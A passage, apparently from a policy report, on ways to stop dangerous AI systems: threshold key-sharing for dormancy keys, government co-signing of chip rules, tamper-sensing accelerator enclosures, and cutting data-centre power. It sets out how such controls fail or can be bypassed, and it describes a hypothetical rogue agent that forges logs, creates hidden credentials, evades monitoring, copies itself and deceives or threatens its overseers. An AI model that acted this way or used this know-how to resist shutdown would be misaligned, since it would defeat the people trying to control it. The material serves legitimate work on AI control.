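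Holders can also force dormancy if *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse, because fewer than *k* willing holders then remain. That means three refusals under a 3-of-5 rule and two under a 4-of-5 rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the number of votes needed to block a decision as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If two of five holders refuse under a 3-of-5 rule, the other three can still approve.

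| Rule | Renewal succeeds | Attacker obtains enough shares | Refusals that force dormancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% | 1 |

The choice of *k* therefore determines both how hard the model is to start and how easy it is to stop. Raising *k* from three to four lets two holders stop the model, whether they are worried about safety, corrupt or unavailable. If each holder is compromised with probability 0.05, this change makes theft about 40 times less likely, but it raises the chance that an attacker controls enough holders to force a false stop from 0.12% to 2.3%.

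Frequent renewals make unreachable holders a bigger problem. With one renewal attempt a month, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10% under 3-of-5 and about 64% under 4-of-5. Allowing several days for each renewal would help, since a holder who misses one call can answer the next.

If keyholders refuse to release the key to encrypted weights, the refusal takes effect only when a machine next needs the key, unless the enclave program also requires regular approval. A permanently lost share counts as a permanent refusal, so under a 3-of-5 rule, nobody can ever restart the model once three shares are lost.

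The key holders may share a weakness, as redundant stop channels can. If there were a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed all five at once, perhaps because they used the same security module, the chance of theft under 3-of-5 would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Holders in different organizations with different equipment would be safer but might take longer to agree in an emergency.

Separate rules for stopping and waking the model would make the two less dependent on each other. For example, any one holder could order a stop, but waking the model would require three. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for firmware, with major changes requiring more signatures than minor ones. Letting any one holder stop the model would favour safety, but a malicious or mistaken holder could then interrupt it repeatedly.

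### Approval by several governments

Some researchers have proposed governments as the holders. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo outlining an early version of the idea, proposed requiring several parties to sign the rules that chips enforce and requiring developers to encrypt weights so that only chips with those controls could use them. Its goal was to have prototypes by the end of 2025.

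Aarne and Petrie work out how governments might share such control over chips. In their basic arrangement, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chips lock if nobody renews it. A majority of the group can extend the current version, so one government can't shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign a new one.

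The extension rule requires only a majority of signatures, so that no single government can block renewal. If renewal needed every signature, a government that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips could withhold its signature and disable its rivals' chips while its own kept working. In a group of three, however, two states could still threaten the third.

If the threshold were so low that one signature could extend the rules, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, to prevent conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to further research.

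Aarne and Petrie also consider operating licences for chips, where the choice of threshold has even clearer political effects. If a chip needs a licence from only one of several major states, it stops only when all of them refuse. This protects countries from being cut off by a rival, but it makes an emergency stop slow and perhaps impossible. If each bloc can instead disable much of the others' computing power, any one of them can stop a dangerous project. Each would also have a powerful bargaining tool, which they see as a possible benefit because states that had fallen behind could press the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

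Whether governments would stay in such an agreement is uncertain. Aarne and Petrie model two states and give continued cooperation a value of 1. Winning an AI race has value *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe has value 0. If an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, and the first state to break the agreement otherwise wins with probability *q*, neither state gains by breaking it as long as:

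*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 0.1, the agreement holds if *q* is below 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit falls to 0.56, and a modest head start could tempt a state to leave. Rules enforced by chips could make the problem worse, because a state that escaped its own locks would have a lead while its rivals worked out how to remove theirs. The model shows what the result depends on, but nobody has measured these values.

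No working version exists. Ansari lists unanswered questions, including who should choose the signatories, how they should manage their keys and what should happen when one doesn't respond. A dead-man's switch would have to treat a missing response as a refusal.

The strongest political objection concerns sovereignty. Ansari argues that remote disablement would give a few chip-producing states, especially the United States, leverage over countries that import chips, and that better engineering can't remove this conflict. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of AI treaties often cite as a model, inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and cannot switch them off remotely.

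Encrypted weights raise the same objection even without special chips. NVIDIA's reference design lets a model provider control the key when the model runs on a customer's premises, possibly in another country. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that a government could also order a company to stop releasing keys abroad. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states sharing a model might instead want a guarantee that the recipient can use its copy privately and the provider can't take it back. The provider couldn't hold a dormancy key for such a copy.

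Giving the importing country some of the shares would reduce its dependence but wouldn't settle the dispute. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, the other holders can keep a country from starting the model unless it has *k* shares itself, and with *k* shares it can start the model without them.

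## Tamper switches and tamper-sensing enclosures

Dividing a key among several governments achieves little if someone can open the machine and disconnect the circuit that checks for the key. Tamper sensors guard against this by detecting when someone opens the case, cuts through its wall, heats a chip or touches a circuit with a probe.

Tamper sensors can't detect that a model is misbehaving, because the case stays shut when a model lies to its operators or breaks into another company's servers. Their main purpose is to stop people from removing the off-switch, and they trigger a shutdown only when somebody tries. A person or a monitoring program still has to decide to stop a dangerous model.

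### Types of sensor

| Sensor | What sets it off | Speed | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | The cover moves away from a contact | Almost immediate | Needed if it must work while unplugged |
| Seal | Someone breaks or removes it | None until an inspector looks | None |
| Conductive mesh | Damage changes the mesh's resistance or capacitance | Milliseconds | Needed if it must work while unplugged |
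| Radio | Radio waves travel differently inside the case | Depends on how often the radio measures | Needed if it must work while unplugged |
| Enclosure that generates its own key | Damage changes the measurements behind the key | Possibly seconds, at start-up | None while the machine is off |

A lid switch works like the one that turns on a refrigerator light. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a commercial security module in a hard metal case, where an internal switch erases the module's secrets when the lid is removed. The switch doesn't detect someone cutting through the side of the case, because the lid never moves.

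A seal needs no electronics. Entrust's manual *Physical Security* explains how the nShield Edge, a small hardware security module, combines a seal with epoxy, a hard resin that covers the sensitive parts and makes them difficult to reach. Damage to the epoxy would also be visible, but an inspector can't see inside the case and so has to rely on the seal on the outside for evidence of tampering.

Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials. Data centres usually have cameras already. Some older seals can be defeated, but it would be difficult to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's accelerators. This is more reassuring for a treaty that limits huge training runs than for a shutdown, because the largest Llama 3 model needs only a little over ten H100s to run.

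A conductive mesh protects the whole wall of an enclosure. Engineers lay a thin conductor back and forth around the enclosure, and a circuit continuously measures an electrical property such as resistance or capacitance. Resistance changes sharply if a drill or blade cuts the conductor. Capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring conductors hold at a given voltage, can change when someone bends the wall or brings a metal tool close to it, even if nothing breaks. A hole narrower than the gap between conductors might pass between them undetected.

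Radio sensing covers the space inside the enclosure as well as its wall. *Anti-Tamper Radio* proposes a design in which a transmitter inside the case sends out a signal and a receiver measures it after it bounces off the walls and components. A monitor compares this measurement with a stored reference and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Fans and temperature changes can also alter the reflections, so the monitor has to allow some variation, and a probe that causes less than that would go unnoticed.

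The evidence for radio sensing is still limited. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne noted that tests of the prototype had used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) questions the original proposal's assumption that attackers could not predict how tampering would affect the signal, because they might simulate the enclosure or build a copy to practise on. The paper adds a panel whose reflections can be changed electronically, which should make the fingerprint harder to imitate.

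#### Enclosures that generate a key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns small, accidental differences between manufactured objects into a cryptographic key. Many chips already use the differences between their memory cells in this way, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect the rest of the chip from tampering. To do that, the key has to come from the enclosure itself, for example from the electrical properties of a mesh in its wall:

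1. When the machine starts, a circuit measures the mesh.
2. The circuit calculates a key from the measurements.
3. The key decrypts data that the machine needs.
4. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements are different, the calculation gives the wrong key and the data stay unreadable.

The key does not exist while the machine is off, so the enclosure needs no battery to protect it. But once the machine is running, the key and the decrypted data are in its memory, and checking the enclosure by generating the key again might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. O'Gara and colleagues describe a combined design in which the same circuit switches to continuous monitoring after start-up and deletes the key and the decrypted data if it detects tampering.

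The encrypted data also have to be something the attacker can't get elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the accelerator's firmware, or the settings the manufacturer tunes to make the chip work properly. But a sophisticated attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every chip that uses it, and one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it. This kind of enclosure therefore seems better suited to protecting a model's encrypted weights than to keeping the accelerator from running.

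Some attacks don't break the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors for radiation, laser light, sudden voltage changes, temperature, and the rate of temperature change. They also suggest using several sensors that can each trigger the response, so that disabling one does not prevent it.

### Detecting tampering while the power is off

If the sensors stop working when the machine is unplugged, an attacker can unplug it before opening it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries or capacitors. They also suggest powering the sensors during shipment, much as hauliers keep food refrigerated, because someone could otherwise open the hardware undetected before it reaches the data centre.

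Designers have to choose what happens when the battery runs down. If the sensors stop, the enclosure is unprotected. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* mentions a fail-safe in which electrical power holds back a self-destruct mechanism, so that losing power sets it off. De-energise-to-trip systems in chemical plants work similarly, but a false trip there only stops the plant, whereas a flat battery here would destroy an accelerator. An emergency power cut would also destroy it, unless a backup supply kept the mechanism from firing.

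Applying the same principle to a key would be less drastic. If the key is stored in battery-backed volatile memory, a flat battery erases the key and the machine stops working. An outside party with a copy of the key could then inspect the machine, replace the battery and reload the key.

### What the sensor can trigger

The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are:

1. **Alarm.** The enclosure notifies someone and the accelerator keeps running.
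2. **Halt.** The accelerator stops but remains intact.
3. **Key erasure.** The enclosure deletes secrets that the machine needs.
4. **Permanent disablement.** The accelerator can never be used again.

An alarm may not arrive if the attacker has cut the network connection. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator instead send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation. An issuer could also refuse new licences to a chip that had stopped sending the signal, though this would fail if somebody had already bypassed the licence check.

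A halt is faster and is easy to reverse after a false alarm. It makes the model dormant if restarting the accelerator requires outside approval. But it offers limited protection against someone who already has the case open, because they may be able to remove the halting circuit.

Key erasure, which engineers call zeroization, leaves the attacker less to exploit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting a key that the GPU needs to start, and note that some commercial hardware security modules already erase their keys when tampered with. If the outside party keeps a copy of the key, the machine can return to service after an inspection, so this response is compatible with dormancy. The enclosure would also have to clear any readable weights from the accelerator's memory.

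Erasing keys stops a chip only if the chip needs them to run. Petrie's main design for security blocks has no secret key to erase, so an attacker who physically bypassed the blocks could use the chip to run any model they had in readable form.

For this reason, Petrie and Aarne distinguish between two goals. If the aim is to prevent data theft, the enclosure should delete the data and keys and report the deletion. If the aim is to control what the accelerator does in future, tampering should permanently disable the chip before the attacker can get past its controls.

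### Ways to disable a chip permanently

The least physically destructive options make the chip unusable without visible damage. O'Gara and colleagues mention blowing fuses or deleting calibration values the chip needs to communicate. Petrie and Aarne propose spreading thousands or millions of one-time memory bits through the chip and designing it to work only if they have a particular pattern, so that changing many of them at once would permanently disable it. They consider this highly effective, but manufacturers would have to design it in from the start.

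The more destructive options damage the chip with excess voltage or intense heat. Petrie and Aarne think fairly simple circuits could add the voltage method to existing accelerators, but they describe the heat method as more experimental.

At the security conference BSides Las Vegas in August 2025, a speaker proposed using small explosive charges. The talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), reports eight trials on NVIDIA's P100, a data-centre GPU three generations older than the H100. Four trials destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect.

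The set-up varied between trials, so these results don't give a failure rate for any one design. The recommended arrangement destroyed the chip in the only trial that used it, but one trial is weak evidence for the talk's claim that the method is reliable. The talk also calls the method suitable for immediate deployment, but it leaves for future work both a certified container for safe handling and transport and a connection to an advanced tamper-detection system. The trials confirm that people can destroy a GPU deliberately, but they provide little evidence about whether an enclosure could do it at the right moment.

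Copies of the model's weights usually exist elsewhere, so destroying the chip only denies the attacker an unlocked accelerator. Key erasure therefore seems the better default for a dormancy key that protects encrypted weights. Permanent disablement is easier to justify for chip licences when the likely attacker is a government or a well-funded company that could study the opened hardware for months.

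### The record of secure coprocessors

Tamper-responsive enclosures are already established for much smaller computers. A secure coprocessor, the core of many hardware security modules, consists of a processor and its keys in a sealed package with sensors and, usually, a battery. If a sensor trips, a circuit clears the memory that holds the keys.

The US government certifies such devices under a standard called FIPS 140, which has four levels. The levels cover software and access controls as well as hardware, but the main physical requirements are roughly as follows:

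| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase secrets when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device that erase secrets if someone breaks in from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

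In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, the highest, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. The current number may differ, partly because the standards agency NIST planned to retire certificates from the previous version of the standard in September 2026.

Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken those four devices, although researchers did break an older IBM coprocessor. This good record is hard to interpret because the makers publish little about their sensors, and an intelligence agency that defeated one of the devices would have good reason to keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne think a national government could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and they say the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

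The certificates are also about protecting secrets. A Level 4 coprocessor shows that a commercial product can detect a break-in and erase its keys in time, but not that an enclosure can permanently disable a large accelerator.

### Why accelerators are harder to enclose

Much of the research on tamper protection deals with smart cards and other low-power devices, as O'Gara and colleagues note. An accelerator produces far more heat, which has to escape through an enclosure designed to keep everything out. Petrie and Aarne put NVIDIA's B200 at up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A rack of 72 such chips would give off about 86 kilowatts, not counting the processors, network cards and other parts.

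The barrier can go either between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, or around both. If it goes between them, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to cross it.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could detect changes to the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar layer. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so no pipe would need to enter. Each of these ideas would need testing on accelerators running at full power.

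#### Repairs and the size of the enclosure

Technicians have to replace accelerators that break, and opening an enclosure to do so looks much like an attack, so operators would need a procedure for authorizing each opening. Petrie and Aarne warn that people could use maintenance to disguise tampering. It would be safer never to reopen the enclosure.

Whether that is practical depends on how many accelerators the enclosure holds. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing a repair in any year, and failures are independent, a tray of four has an 18.5% chance of needing at least one repair that year, and a rack of 72 has a 97.5% chance.

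| Boundary | Chance of at least one repair in a year | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 5% | Attackers would probably need specialized tools | Needs close integration with each chip design |
| Tray of 4 | 18.5% | Can follow standard tray dimensions | Many cables and pipes cross the boundary |
| Rack of 72 | 97.5% | Fast links between accelerators stay inside | One break-in exposes 72 accelerators |
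| Building | Practically certain | Can use existing guards and cameras | Everyone who does repairs works inside the boundary |

Larger enclosures are probably quicker to build because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular chip. They are also more tempting to attack. Someone who wanted to run the largest Llama 3 model on stolen H100s would have to defeat more than ten chip-sized enclosures, but only a single large one.

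An operator could leave a rack sealed and accept that some of its accelerators will fail. At the same 5% rate, about ten of the 72 would fail within three years, so the rack would need about ten spares to keep its original capacity. Solid-state drives already include spare memory for the same reason. Petrie and Aarne say tolerating failed chips would be easier in NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in a grid of Google's TPUs, where one dead chip complicates routing data between the others.

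Operators could also combine boundaries, using a sensor around each chip to protect the off-switch circuits and a locked, monitored rack to make it harder to bring tools near them. If the outer layer only raised an alarm, technicians could open it for routine work without erasing anything.

### False alarms

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure, and each enclosure has 0.001 false alarms a year. The whole site would then have:

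10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a year

That is about one false alarm every five weeks. A 90-day training run would have an average of about 2.5, and about a 92% chance of at least one.

If the response is a halt, an extra interruption every five weeks would hardly matter, since Meta's Llama 3 training run continued despite more than eight a day. Recovering from key erasure would take longer, because someone would have to inspect the machine and reload the key, but a well-organized operator could handle ten such visits a year.

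A destructive response destroys hardware every time it is triggered. At an illustrative price of $40,000 per accelerator, ten false alarms a year would destroy $400,000 worth of hardware, or 0.1% of the value of the site's accelerators. That is well below the 1 to 2% increase in cost that Petrie and Aarne roughly guess would be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances. But it excludes lost work and damage to neighbouring equipment, and explosives or intense heat would also endanger staff.

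A fault that affected many enclosures at once would be much worse. A failed cooling system could set off thousands of temperature sensors, and a faulty batch of batteries could disable thousands of enclosures within a few weeks. The average of ten a year excludes such faults. If a single fault destroyed all 10,000 accelerators, it would cost $400 million.

Making the enclosures larger doesn't reduce the average loss. If the same 10,000 accelerators were in racks of 72, there would be about 139 enclosures and one false alarm every seven years or so, but each alarm would destroy 72 accelerators, so the average loss would still be ten a year. In practice, a rack would probably have more false alarms than a chip-sized enclosure, because it has more wall to monitor.

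Adding sensors makes tampering harder to miss but causes more false alarms, the same trade-off as with redundant stop channels. If any one of five sensors per enclosure can trigger the response, and each averages 0.001 false alarms a year, a site with 10,000 enclosures would have about 50 false alarms a year, or roughly one a week. Requiring two sensors to agree would remove most of these, but an attacker who disabled all but one of the sensors could then get in without triggering the response.

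Most alarms could be false even with good sensors, because real break-ins should be rare. If a site had ten false alarms and one real attack a year, and the sensors caught the attack, ten of its eleven alarms would be false. Staff might come to assume that each new alarm was false too.

A graded response could limit the damage. For example, one sensor might halt the accelerator, while a second would erase its keys, and destruction would require clear evidence that someone had broken through the wall. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype for military devices. The prototype had layered responses and a way to recover afterwards, which reduced false alarms, and it learned to recognize two kinds of normal conditions and four kinds of physical attack. A data centre would need its own training data, and the system might not recognize an attack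 unlike any in that data.

### Enclosures for accelerators in 2026

According to a recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong, the company TamperSec is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware that prevent attackers from modifying chips at nanometre scale, stealing weights or disabling on-chip controls. This is the company's description of its own product, so it is weak evidence of how well the enclosure works. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed tamper-proof accelerator enclosures, including TamperSec's, among proposed solutions.

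Security standards have begun to require this kind of protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets out how to protect AI models from the most capable attackers. It requires accelerators with security features that protect the model even if someone physically attacks the hardware. It also requires shielded racks for the machines that hold the most sensitive models, to block radio emissions that could reveal secrets, but these racks don't detect tampering unless someone adds sensors.

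Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years, with usable results in one to three years. They gave tamper-resistant designs a lower priority because they expected companies to develop them anyway to protect valuable model weights from theft.

Operators who need protection sooner can treat the building as the enclosure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a method, which should work with existing hardware, for checking how a data centre uses its accelerators. The method relies on guards, access controls and inspections to make sure devices are installed and wired correctly, and it never uses seals or PUFs as the only defence. The same approach could protect a circuit breaker or a licence-checking device today. It would not help if the people who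 control the building want to keep the AI system running.

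## Cutting the power, and who may order it

The people who control a data centre can already stop every model in it by cutting the power, without special chips or sensors. They have to cut it between the machines and the backup batteries and generators, which keep the machines running when the grid fails. If the operator refuses, somebody else needs the legal authority to compel it, and in the United States getting that authority could take too long.

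### From the server to the grid

Electricity normally travels from the utility's substation through the building's main breakers, a bank of batteries, a panel in the room, a power strip in the rack and the server's own power supply before it reaches an accelerator. A person can break the circuit at several of these points. Some of the switches are physical contacts that a person moves, while networked software controls others.

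| Point | Physical switch | Networked command | What loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's power supply | Pulling the cords | Yes, through the management controller | One server |
| Rack's distribution unit | Breakers on the unit | Only on "switched" models | Part or all of a rack |
| Room | Emergency power-off button | Usually none | Everything on the room's circuits |
| Building's main breakers | Handle or button on the breaker | Often | The building's grid supply |
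| Grid connection | A utility crew at the substation | Usually, from the utility's control room | The site's grid supply |

Most data-centre servers have at least two power supplies on separate circuits, so unplugging a server means pulling every cord. The management controller can turn the server off remotely, but it can also turn the server back on.

A rack's power distribution unit is a heavy-duty power strip. A switched unit has a relay behind each outlet, which lets an administrator restart a frozen server from another city. The same relays could quickly cut power to the servers running a model, but anyone who took over the administrator's account, possibly including the AI system, could turn it back on.

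An emergency power-off button is usually a covered red button near the exit, intended for fires and electrical accidents. It is wired to the breakers that feed the room, so it can work even if an intruder controls every computer in the building. Many of these buttons use a shunt trip, a coil that opens the breaker when current flows through it. This design is called energise-to-trip, and a fault in it can go unnoticed. An undervoltage release opens the breaker when its current stops, which is called de-energise-to-trip. Some operators omit the button where electrical rules allow, because people have pressed such buttons by accident.

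Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many machines and have no single plug. If a model ran on 10,000 accelerators in racks of 72, a technician who needed a minute for each of the 139 racks would take more than two hours to shut them all down. Buttons that cut power to a whole room would be much faster, but they would also switch off every other customer's machines in that room.

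The breaker also has to stay open, which electricians ensure with a method called lockout. Before working on a circuit, each worker puts a personal padlock on the open breaker, and nobody can close it until every worker has removed their lock. The padlock is literally a dormancy key, because a model can't take it off. Five people with one padlock each would work like a 5-of-5 rule for a cryptographic key. Padlocks are easy to cut, so they would need a guard.

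### Batteries and generators

If only the grid connection fails, a typical data centre keeps computing:

1. The utility opens its breaker, or a fault on the grid interrupts the supply.
2. Batteries take over at once and can usually power the servers for several minutes.
3. The building's control system starts the generators, typically in less than a minute.
4. An automatic switch connects the servers to the generators.
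5. The generators run until somebody stops them or the fuel runs out.

The model doesn't pause at any step. To stop it, somebody has to open a switch between the backup supplies and the servers, or shut off both the utility power and the backup supplies. A room's emergency button normally disconnects the servers from the batteries, but the utility's breaker doesn't.

Waiting for the backup generators to run out of fuel would be slow. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and its diesel generators burn a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. It would need 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day. If its tanks held two days' supply, the model would keep running for that long after grid power was cut. After that, the site would need 20 deliveries a day from tankers carrying 30,000 litres each. Police could block the deliveries fairly easily, but by then a dangerous system would have had 48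 hours to copy itself, and the building's power-monitoring software could have warned it that something was wrong.

The US government has relied on data centres' ability to run without the grid. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Energy Department told East Coast data centres in July to use their generators, to leave more power for residents' air conditioning.

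Some sites barely depend on the grid. Jacobs describes in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* how xAI powered its data centres in Memphis with gas turbines, eventually 35 of them at the initial site. An electric utility has no breaker that would stop servers powered by on-site turbines, so somebody would have to shut down the turbines or close the gas supply.

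The Environmental Protection Agency has some authority over these turbines because they must meet clean-air rules, but using that authority takes time. Opponents were disputing the permits in 2025, and in September 2026 *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) still described permit fights and dozens of temporary turbines powering the site's expansion. Pollution law was never meant for emergencies, so this is weak evidence of how fast a government could act against a dangerous model, but it shows that officials can't count on an existing permit system to cut the power quickly.

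### Whether US officials could order a cut

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. The paper treats a grid cut as the last of six increasingly drastic responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

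| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily from the network, or revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
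| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the site's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

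Nearly all the switches inside the building belong to rung 4, so a cooperative data-centre operator could still stop the machines in minutes. The white paper's conclusion applies when the operator won't or can't act. A court could order an unwilling operator to shut down, but that would take time.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why responses short of a grid cut might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or may be unable to because the system acts autonomously. The system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it. People may also take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable AI system could cause all of these failures by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people responsible.

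The ladder is less reassuring than it looks because its rungs share a weakness, as redundant stop channels can. For illustration, suppose each of the first five rungs failed independently one time in ten. All five would then fail together in only one of every 100,000 emergencies. If there were also a 1% chance that a single deception defeated all five, the chance of all five failing would be slightly more than 1%, about a thousand times higher.

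#### A moderately dangerous system

The white paper's main scenario is a moderately capable system running on hardware that people can identify. It doesn't base its case on a threat to civilization, because officials facing one might ignore the legal obstacles.

In the example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs that show nothing unusual.

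Monitoring has failed here because the logs are false. Revoking credentials fails because the list of credentials is incomplete, and the developer can't shut down a model it doesn't operate. The owner of the shared data centre could still cut power to the rented machines. If the owner refused, perhaps because its customer's records looked normal and it feared a lawsuit, the government would need to compel it to cut the power.

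The scenario seems a fair test of the law because each step resembles something companies already do or AI agents have done in some form. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have obtained credentials their operators didn't know about and have shown signs of evading monitoring in tests. But the scenario assumes that the agent stays on the rented hardware. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before anyone issues an order.

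#### Finding the machines and compelling the owner

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that nobody might know where the agent is running. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so many more sites could host a rogue agent than could have trained it, and these sites are smaller and less visible.

Investigators would have to search more than 800 very large American data centres, plus the smaller ones. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S.* reports on a Harvard study of 403 very large sites. The study's lead author, Gianluca Guidi, says the country now has more than twice as many. Company records would normally narrow the search, but an agent that had created its own accounts might be running on machines its operator had never rented.

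Backup power could also keep a data centre running after an order to cut its electricity. The white paper cites two recent events in which on-site supplies did this after data centres lost their grid connection. This is probably its most solid technical point, since backup systems are designed for such outages. An order that covered the generators and batteries too would avoid the problem, but the utility doesn't control equipment on the site. Officials would need the operator's cooperation or their own technicians there.

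Better equipment helps less with the legal problems. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports the white paper's finding that American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. Lawmakers wrote the rules for a power system in which an event inside one building didn't suddenly threaten people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself.

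Divided authority may add to the delay. According to Compute Law Blog, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has traditionally governed how power plants connect to the grid, while state utility commissions govern how large customers such as data centres connect. The blog is anonymous and discusses new connections rather than emergency disconnections, so it is only weak evidence that states would control a shutdown. It does suggest that a utility might tell a federal official who phoned during an emergency that someone else had to make the decision.

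Grid operators do sometimes interrupt large customers, but they do it to manage electricity shortages. PJM, which serves nearly 70 million people in 13 states, has paid factories and other large users to stop operating during shortages. The Independent's *East coast could soon get rolling blackouts during summer* reports that PJM also proposed cutting power to data centres at such times. Amazon, Microsoft and Google opposed the plan, saying it unfairly singled out data centres, and offered a voluntary alternative. Utilities evidently have the physical means to cut off chosen customers. But a rule that applies only during shortages would not help against a dangerous AI system when electricity is plentiful.

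Cutting the power is most promising where a dangerous system needs a large and conspicuous site. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument and gives large training runs and major data centres as examples. It adds that energy regulation could require companies to disclose what they are running and where. Such a register would help locate the machines before an emergency began, and would probably be easier to introduce than legal authority to disconnect them.

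### What a power cut costs

A sudden power cut loses any unsaved work. If a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, like the one that trained Meta's largest Llama 3 model, saved its progress every hour, a cut at a random moment would waste half an hour of work on average, or 8,000 accelerator-hours. At an illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour, that is $16,000. Leaving the cluster idle for a day would waste $768,000. Most of the cost therefore comes from how long the shutdown lasts, so an operator who fears a false alarm has more reason to ask for a quick review than to worry about unsaved work.

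Lost revenue and disruption to customers could be much larger. Vermeer of RAND and *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, both describe companies' reluctance to switch off systems that earn money. That reluctance would be stronger in a shared building, where the operator would also interrupt customers unconnected to the incident. Guidi told CBS News that emails, photographs and streamed television pass through such buildings. Hospitals and emergency services may depend on them too.

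Cutting power to a wider area would be far worse. The Independent reports that more than 200 people died in Texas in the winter of 2021, when utilities imposed rolling blackouts during freezing weather to keep the grid from collapsing. Officials who couldn't find the right building might feel pressure to disconnect several, though nobody proposes blacking out a region to stop one AI agent.

#### The effect on the grid

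Power stations have to match their output, second by second, to what customers use. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce too much electricity. Their turbines speed up, the grid's frequency rises above its normal level (60 cycles a second in North America), and the stations have to reduce their output.

An incident on 10 July 2024 gives some idea of the scale. About 1,500 megawatts of load suddenly dropped off the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves the eastern United States and much of eastern Canada, according to a second-hand account by AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certificates. Voltage-sensitive facilities such as data centres can disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generation when they detect a brief dip. The incident prompted grid operators to change how they model data centres, and they now plan for sudden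 losses of this kind.

How much the frequency rises depends on the size of the grid. While the imbalance lasts, and before any controls respond, the frequency changes at a rate of approximately:

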